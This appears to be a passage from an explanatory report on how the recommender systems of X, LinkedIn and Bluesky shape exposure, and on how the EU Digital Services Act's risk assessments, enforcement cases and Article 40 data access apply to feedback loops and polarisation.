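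Outsiders also can't easily tell whether the public code matches the system that X runs. In July, Musk promised to let third parties check this, according to TechNews (2026) in *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*. Pensler, in *Auf GitHub*, reports that unnamed researchers saw the August code before its release, but seeing the code early doesn't establish that it matches the running system. The main concern so far has been that material is missing, not that it is fake. Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, wrote that the 2023 release was highly redacted but that he saw nothing to suggest the published parts weren't authentic.

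The live system also keeps changing. X updated its public repository again on 10 September, according to SpaceXAI's GitHub page. In October, Musk said that X was developing models to predict viewing time and whether people finish reading a post, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). With such models, posts that people read without replying to could rank higher, so an analysis based on August's scoring weights might soon be out of date.

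### LinkedIn and Bluesky

LinkedIn uses a language model more directly. Its Profile Relevance model helps choose posts from people a member does not follow. According to Hutchinson (2026), in *LinkedIn explains its improved content recommendation system*, the system summarises a member's profile and posting history, then uses embeddings from a language model to match the summary with posts. The match takes account of topic, location, job title, company, industry, seniority and education.

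Two members with identical clicks could therefore get different posts because one is a manager and the other is a trainee. That may be what they want, but it could also keep trainees from seeing posts that would help them become managers. LinkedIn's list of factors suggests which groups to compare. As on X, records of which posts members were shown are needed to tell whether the groups' exposure separates over time.

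Users of Attie, Bluesky's feed builder, describe the feed they want, so the system does not have to infer it from clicks. Someone who wants local news from several political sides can ask for it. Polarised exposure could still occur if groups ask for different things or if the language model interprets similar requests differently. Users could at least compare the feed with their request, whereas a ranker trained on engagement gives them no stated objective to check against.

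### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms, and its strictest duties apply to the largest ones. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess systemic risks from their services, including their recommenders, every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to civic debate or mental health. Article 35 requires platforms to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they identify.

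Neither article specifies a measure of exposure, a threshold for harmful exposure or a period over which to track a feedback loop. There is a case for this flexibility because the same rules cover shops, search engines and video apps, and any single measure would miss some patterns. The Gini coefficient, for example, does not detect a split between groups. But if each platform chooses its own evidence, outsiders may be unable to tell whether exposure has become more polarised since the previous report.

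The assessments are also poorly timed for studying feedback loops. An assessment before launch has to rely on simulations or short trials, because the loop has barely begun. A yearly assessment may cover several rankers. If X's live system changed as often as its public code did in 2026, an average over the year would combine the effects of different rankers.

### The cases against X and TikTok

On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into Grok's functions on X, mainly because people had used the chatbot to make sexualised images of real people. It also extended its December 2023 investigation into how X manages risks from its recommenders (both announced in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). According to *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* (Bellissens, 2026), the extended case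 covers the Grok-based recommender. The sexualised images are not evidence about that recommender, since generating images and ranking posts are separate functions.

No public finding on the new ranker appears to have followed. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July the Commission approved X's plan to correct violations of the DSA, but this approval does not establish how the ranker affects exposure. On 3 December, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) still treated the Grok investigation as unresolved.

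Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok as a risk. Her criticism concerns the chatbot, so it is only indirect evidence of how X assesses its ranker. She also gives an example of how little a risk rating can reveal, in which one report classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item", yet people later used Grok to create and share at least 23,000 such images on X. Outsiders could check a low rating for polarised exposure only if the platform named the groups, the measure and the dates.

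In November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the DSA through a "rabbit hole effect". According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more the feed recommends similar ones, including videos about sadness or body image. The finding concerns narrowing and self-reinforcing exposure, not differences in what groups see.

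The Commission's summary describes the mechanism but gives no measure of how fast feeds narrow. The Commission may not need one for its legal case, because it alleges that TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risk adequately. The preliminary finding is therefore better evidence of what the Commission expects from a risk assessment than of how TikTok's feeds behave. TikTok disputes the findings and could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026).

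Meta's case is less relevant to narrowing because it concerns addictive features, and someone can spend too long on a very varied feed. MediaPost's *EU Commission* (2026) reports that in July the Commission named personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram as one of several such features, alongside infinite scrolling and autoplay.

### What access to data could add

Article 40 of the DSA lets approved researchers request data that platforms do not publish, for studies of systemic risks in the EU. This matters because public data rarely include who saw a post. Suppose a clip of a picket line and a clip of stranded commuters each have 1,000 views. From the view counts alone, researchers cannot tell whether two parts of a town had the same exposure, with each supplying half the viewers of both clips, or completely separate exposure, with each part watching a different clip.

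To distinguish polarised from self-reinforcing exposure, researchers would need a sample of accounts with the posts each one saw, the order and time in which they appeared, and the version of the ranker. They could then calculate the gap in exposure between groups every week and check whether it grew. Lists of the candidate posts that the ranker rejected would help them tell whether a change came from the ranker or from the supply of posts.

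A growing gap in such records would not establish that the feedback loop caused it. Results from a platform's internal experiments would be better evidence, particularly if some users had kept an older ranker while others got a new one. Article 40 concerns access to data, so researchers cannot use it to make a platform run such an experiment.

Privacy limits what researchers can safely receive, because a list of the posts someone saw can reveal their politics or an illness. Reporting only group averages would protect individuals but could hide a small group whose feeds had narrowed sharply. Researchers could avoid some of this trade-off by analysing individual records inside a secure system and publishing only results for groups above a minimum size. They would also need platforms to keep records of what users were shown before each change to the ranker, since a sample of current feeds cannot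 show a trend.
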